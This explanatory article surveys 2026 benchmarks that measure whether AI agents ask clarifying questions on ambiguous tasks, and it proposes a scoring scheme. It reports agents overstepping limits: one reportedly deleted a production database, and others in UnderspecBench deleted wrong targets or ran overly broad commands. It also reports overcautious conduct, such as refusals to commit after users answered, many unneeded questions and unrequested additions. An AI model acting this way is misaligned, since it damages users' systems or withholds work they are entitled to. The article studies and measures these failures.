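The first three models score 100% on the complete tasks because the researchers kept only tasks that all three could solve. Asking questions recovered roughly half of the score these models lost, ranging from 48% for Gemini 3 Pro to 58% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per run as Opus 4.5 for a similar gain.

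On 100 incomplete programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 asked clarifying questions in only 11% of runs and solved 79% of tasks whether or not it could ask. Agents had succeeded in every earlier trial of 35 of these tasks, so asking rarely isn't necessarily a fault.

### Questions with a default and an intended reading

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) uses 173 questions about company accounts, each with at least two right answers. Each question has a default reading, which the researchers expect a non-expert to assume, and an intended reading, which only the simulated user knows. The user can answer only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

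When GPT-4o could search company filings but not ask clarifying questions, 37.0% of its answers matched the default reading and 12.1% matched the intended one. The researchers conclude that an ordinary benchmark would report three times the model's true competence. But GPT-4o had no way to learn which reading was intended, so 12.1% isn't a fair measure of its ability either. If answers matching either reading counted as correct, it would score 49.1%.

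Among the models tested on all 173 questions, the best answered 28.9% correctly when it could ask clarifying questions. Five models scored 90% to 95% when given the missing context. Failure to ask explains little of this gap. GPT-4o asked in 99% of its runs, but 87% of its errors were refusals to commit to an answer after the user had replied. Forcing GPT-5 to ask four questions lowered its score from 20.2% to 1.5%.

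The task is also hard for people. Two annotators with financial knowledge, who could ask one yes-or-no question per item, answered 30% of a 50-item sample correctly.

Some of the default readings are doubtful. One item asks for Meta's operating income, which was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. The benchmark's default is the segment's figure, but most people who ask about Meta's income mean the whole company, and a competent asker who wanted the segment's figure would name the segment. Five other annotators, who saw the questions and the source passages, chose the default reading only 66% of the time.

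### What can distort an interactive test

A simulated user who knows the complete task can reveal too much. LHAW's simulated user discusses only the removed details and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgment. FinInteract's context never contains the answer, but a leak still affected one of its training experiments. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 84.3% in that experiment, compared with 12.1% in the main test. The researchers call that accuracy "leak-confounded" and rely instead on what the model asked. Evaluators can look for leaks by sending the simulated user only irrelevant questions and checking whether its replies contain the missing detail.

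The prompt can also change how often a model asks questions. LHAW told Sonnet 4.5 either that a supervisor was waiting to answer questions or that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 runs, the model asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. The supervisor's replies raised the average share of each task completed by 25.6 points, and the executive's raised it by 16.7. A test that tells the model to ask questions measures how well it follows that instruction, so evaluators should also run the test with the prompt that real users get.

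A restrictive reply format may also cause failures, but it wasn't the main problem for GPT-5-mini in FinInteract. The model ended 63% of its runs with an open-ended question, which a user limited to yes or no couldn't answer. When the researchers repeated 50 items with a user who could reply freely, the model still got none right.

### Grading what the model asks

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) grades the clarifying questions an agent asks. GPT-4o wrote three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming problems: one omits the goal, one omits some technical requirements, and one replaces a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user answers the agent's questions, and the grader compares those questions with a list of the missing details.

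An agent can be scored on the share of missing requirements it recovers and the average turn on which it recovers them. GPT5-Coder did best on both, recovering 95.1% in an average of 1.49 turns. Qwen2.5-Coder was the slowest, at 2.40 turns.

The average ignores requirements that the agent never recovers. An agent that recovers only one of four requirements, on its first turn, has an average turn of 1, while an agent that recovers all four, two on the first turn and two on the second, has an average of 1.5. Evaluators therefore need both measures. Because all 2,250 tasks are ambiguous, evaluators can't use the benchmark to tell whether an agent also asks questions about clear tasks.

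### Grading what the agent does

An agent can do more harm by guessing than a chatbot can. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, cite an agent that was reportedly working in a company's test environment when it deleted the production database. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, covers 69 kinds of routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each has 32 versions, which differ in how clearly the instruction states the action and its target, and in how much damage a mistake could do.

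A program compares the system before and after each run. It records a wrong target if the agent changed something other than the intended object, such as by deleting the wrong branch. It records excess scope if the agent did more than the task required, such as by deleting the right branch with an overly broad command. A run can contain both errors.

| Agent software and model | Correct action only | Wrong target | Excess scope | Asked |
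|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% |

DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs, so it had the most correct actions and would rank first on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks. It also had the most errors of both kinds.

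The paper's abstract reports that agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but this counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. When agents acted on an unclear target, they mostly guessed wrong. The share of correct actions fell from 67.9% with a fully named target to 8.6% with the vaguest description. How much damage an action could do made almost no difference to how often agents acted.

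No user replies in this test, so an agent that asks a question can't get credit for a correct action. The "asked" column has to appear alongside the others because asking is often the best response when the instruction fits several objects. How often a model asks also depends on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in OpenCode.

### Estimating the value of a question without a simulated user

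*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids leaks by having no simulated user. It includes seven versions of each of 48 agent tasks. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran each version three times in each of four software environments, for a total of 20,160 runs.

To estimate how much asking could help, they replace the result of each run that contains a question with the same system's average on the complete task. If J is the run's own result (1 for success, 0 for failure), C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, and F is the average on the complete task, the estimate is

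(1 − C) × J + C × F.

Suppose an agent fails all three runs of an incomplete task but asks a question in one of them. If it succeeds in two of three runs of the complete task, the run with the question scores ⅔, and the agent's estimated success rate is (0 + 0 + ⅔) / 3, or 22%.

The table shows averages over all models and environments. Success means that the agent completed the task and obeyed its constraints.

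| Version | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Success | Estimate with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents rarely asked about missing constraints, perhaps because they could finish the work without them. The zero in the last row should be interpreted carefully because the grader enforced rules that had been removed from the request. An agent should know not to open a file of passwords even without being told, but breaking a rule that nobody could infer isn't a model error. The row shows what happens when a user forgets to state a restriction.

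The estimate assumes that any relevant question will get all the missing information, so it gives a vague question as much credit as a precise one. It works better for comparing systems than for predicting how much real replies would help.

### Why unneeded questions must count

*From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows how a perfect score can hide excessive asking. GPT-6.1 Sol turned 50 written briefs for mechanical parts into specifications for an engineering program. It got 44 right and delivered six wrong specifications when it couldn't ask questions, and got all 50 right when it could.

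It asked 59 questions to do so. Only 14 were about the seven briefs that lacked a necessary fact, and the other 45 were about 26 briefs that the researchers considered complete. Five of the six corrections supplied a missing fact. The sixth removed supports that the model had added to a complete brief without being asked.

The simulated user was unusually helpful, supplying the correct facts from the reference if none of the model's suggested answers was right. Yang and Wang therefore treat the perfect score as an upper bound. They also didn't check whether the brief answered each of the 45 questions, so some of the questions may have been reasonable.

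When the model could ask only about values it had marked as assumptions, it asked six questions, none on complete briefs, and got 47 right. Claude Opus 5.5, with no such restriction, asked seven questions and got 46 right. Two of its four errors were unit mistakes, which asking about a missing fact wouldn't have prevented.

Deducting points for each question lets graders compare policies on when to ask. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) use a test based on shopping conversations that gives 1 point for identifying the right product and deducts 1 for a wrong choice and 0.1 for each question. By default, Qwen2.5-7B asked at least one question in 51.9% of the clear cases and none in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It averaged 0.49 points, below the 0.58 for a policy of never asking. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or help with something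 else, so counting question marks would overstate how often it sought clarification.

### A scoring table

The table below lists proposed scores for each kind of response to three kinds of item. An ambiguity is material only if it changes the answer by more than the grading tolerance.

| Response | Clear | Materially ambiguous | Immaterially ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
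| Right answer with a stated assumption | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| An answer for each reading | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| One question, then the right answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A wrong answer scores 2 points less than a right one. The other penalties keep the proportions of the earlier example, so asking a question loses a fifth of that (0.4 points) and a stated assumption that needs correcting loses two fifths (0.8 points). The middle column assumes two equally likely readings.

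A right answer with no clarifying question or stated assumption earns full credit unless the ambiguity is material. When it is material, the answer gives half the users what they want and misleads the other half, for an average score of 0. The grader gives 0 whichever reading the model chose, so luck doesn't affect the score.

A stated assumption lets the misled half of readers correct the model. Each correction lowers the score by 0.8, which leaves an average of 0.6. If the question leaves no important detail open, the note loses 0.1 for wasting the reader's time, so models can't gain by adding a caveat to every answer.

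A response that answers each reading of a materially ambiguous question earns full credit because the user gets the right answer without having to reply. On a clear question, the same approach earns 0 because it puts a wrong answer beside the right one. If the readings lead to the same answer, "yes, in either case" is correct but slightly longer than necessary.

Clarifying questions carry the same penalty on every item. Asking therefore scores higher than a silent guess when the ambiguity is material, but lower than a plain answer when it isn't. Declining earns 0 because it neither helps nor misleads the user. A wrong answer earns −1 even if it states an assumption.

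The next table applies these scores to three versions of the date question.

| Question | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What date is 60 days after 05/01/2026? | 30 June | 0 |
| | 6 March | 0 |
| | 30 June, taking the date as 1 May | 0.6 |
| | 6 March if you mean 5 January, 30 June if you mean 1 May | 1 |
| | asks which date, then answers correctly | 0.6 |
| | asks about the time zone, then answers 30 June | −0.4 |
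| | 5 July | −1 |
| What date is 60 days after 1 May 2026? | 30 June | 1 |
| | asks whether the user means 1 May, then answers 30 June | 0.6 |
| Does the date 60 days after 05/01/2026 fall in 2026? | Yes | 1 |
| | asks about the date order, then answers yes | 0.6 |

In a single-turn test, evaluators can score a clarifying question as AM-Bench does. If the question names the missing detail, the model receives its score on the clear version of the item minus 0.4.

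If one reading is more common, the middle column should change. When a share p of users mean the reading that the model chose, a right answer under that reading scores 2p − 1 on average without a stated assumption and 0.2 + 0.8p with one. At p = 0.9, these scores are 0.8 and 0.92. Both are higher than the 0.6 for asking, so asking is no longer worthwhile.

A simple test of the table is whether it rewards models for recognizing which items are ambiguous and whether the ambiguity is material. Suppose a benchmark has 80 clear items, 15 materially ambiguous ones and 5 immaterially ambiguous ones, and a model can answer all of them correctly once it knows the intended reading.

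| Policy | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always ask | 60 |
| Never ask or state an assumption | 85 |
| Always state an assumption | 85.5 |
| Ask only when the ambiguity is material | 94 |
| Answer each reading only when the ambiguity is material | 100 |

Always asking and asking selectively would both earn 9 points on the 15 materially ambiguous items. The two policies' scores differ only on the other 85 items, so a test of clarification needs clear items as well.

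The engineering study provides a check with real responses. The scores below add 1 for each brief the model handled correctly and subtract 1 for each wrong specification, so they use the actual result of each guess instead of the average of 0. The last two columns compare Khebour and Krishnaswamy's penalty of 0.1 per question with the table's 0.4.

| GPT-6.1 Sol's policy | Right | Wrong | Questions | Score at 0.1 | Score at 0.4 |
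|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 44 | 6 | 0 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| Any questions | 50 | 0 | 59 | 44.1 | 26.4 |
| Only about marked assumptions | 47 | 3 | 6 | 43.4 | 41.6 |

Unrestricted asking scores highest only if the penalty per question is below about 0.11 points. Above about 0.20, it scores worse than never asking. An engineer may accept many questions to avoid building the wrong part, but someone who wants a quick answer may not. Evaluators should therefore publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and questions for each type of item, so that readers can apply their own penalty.
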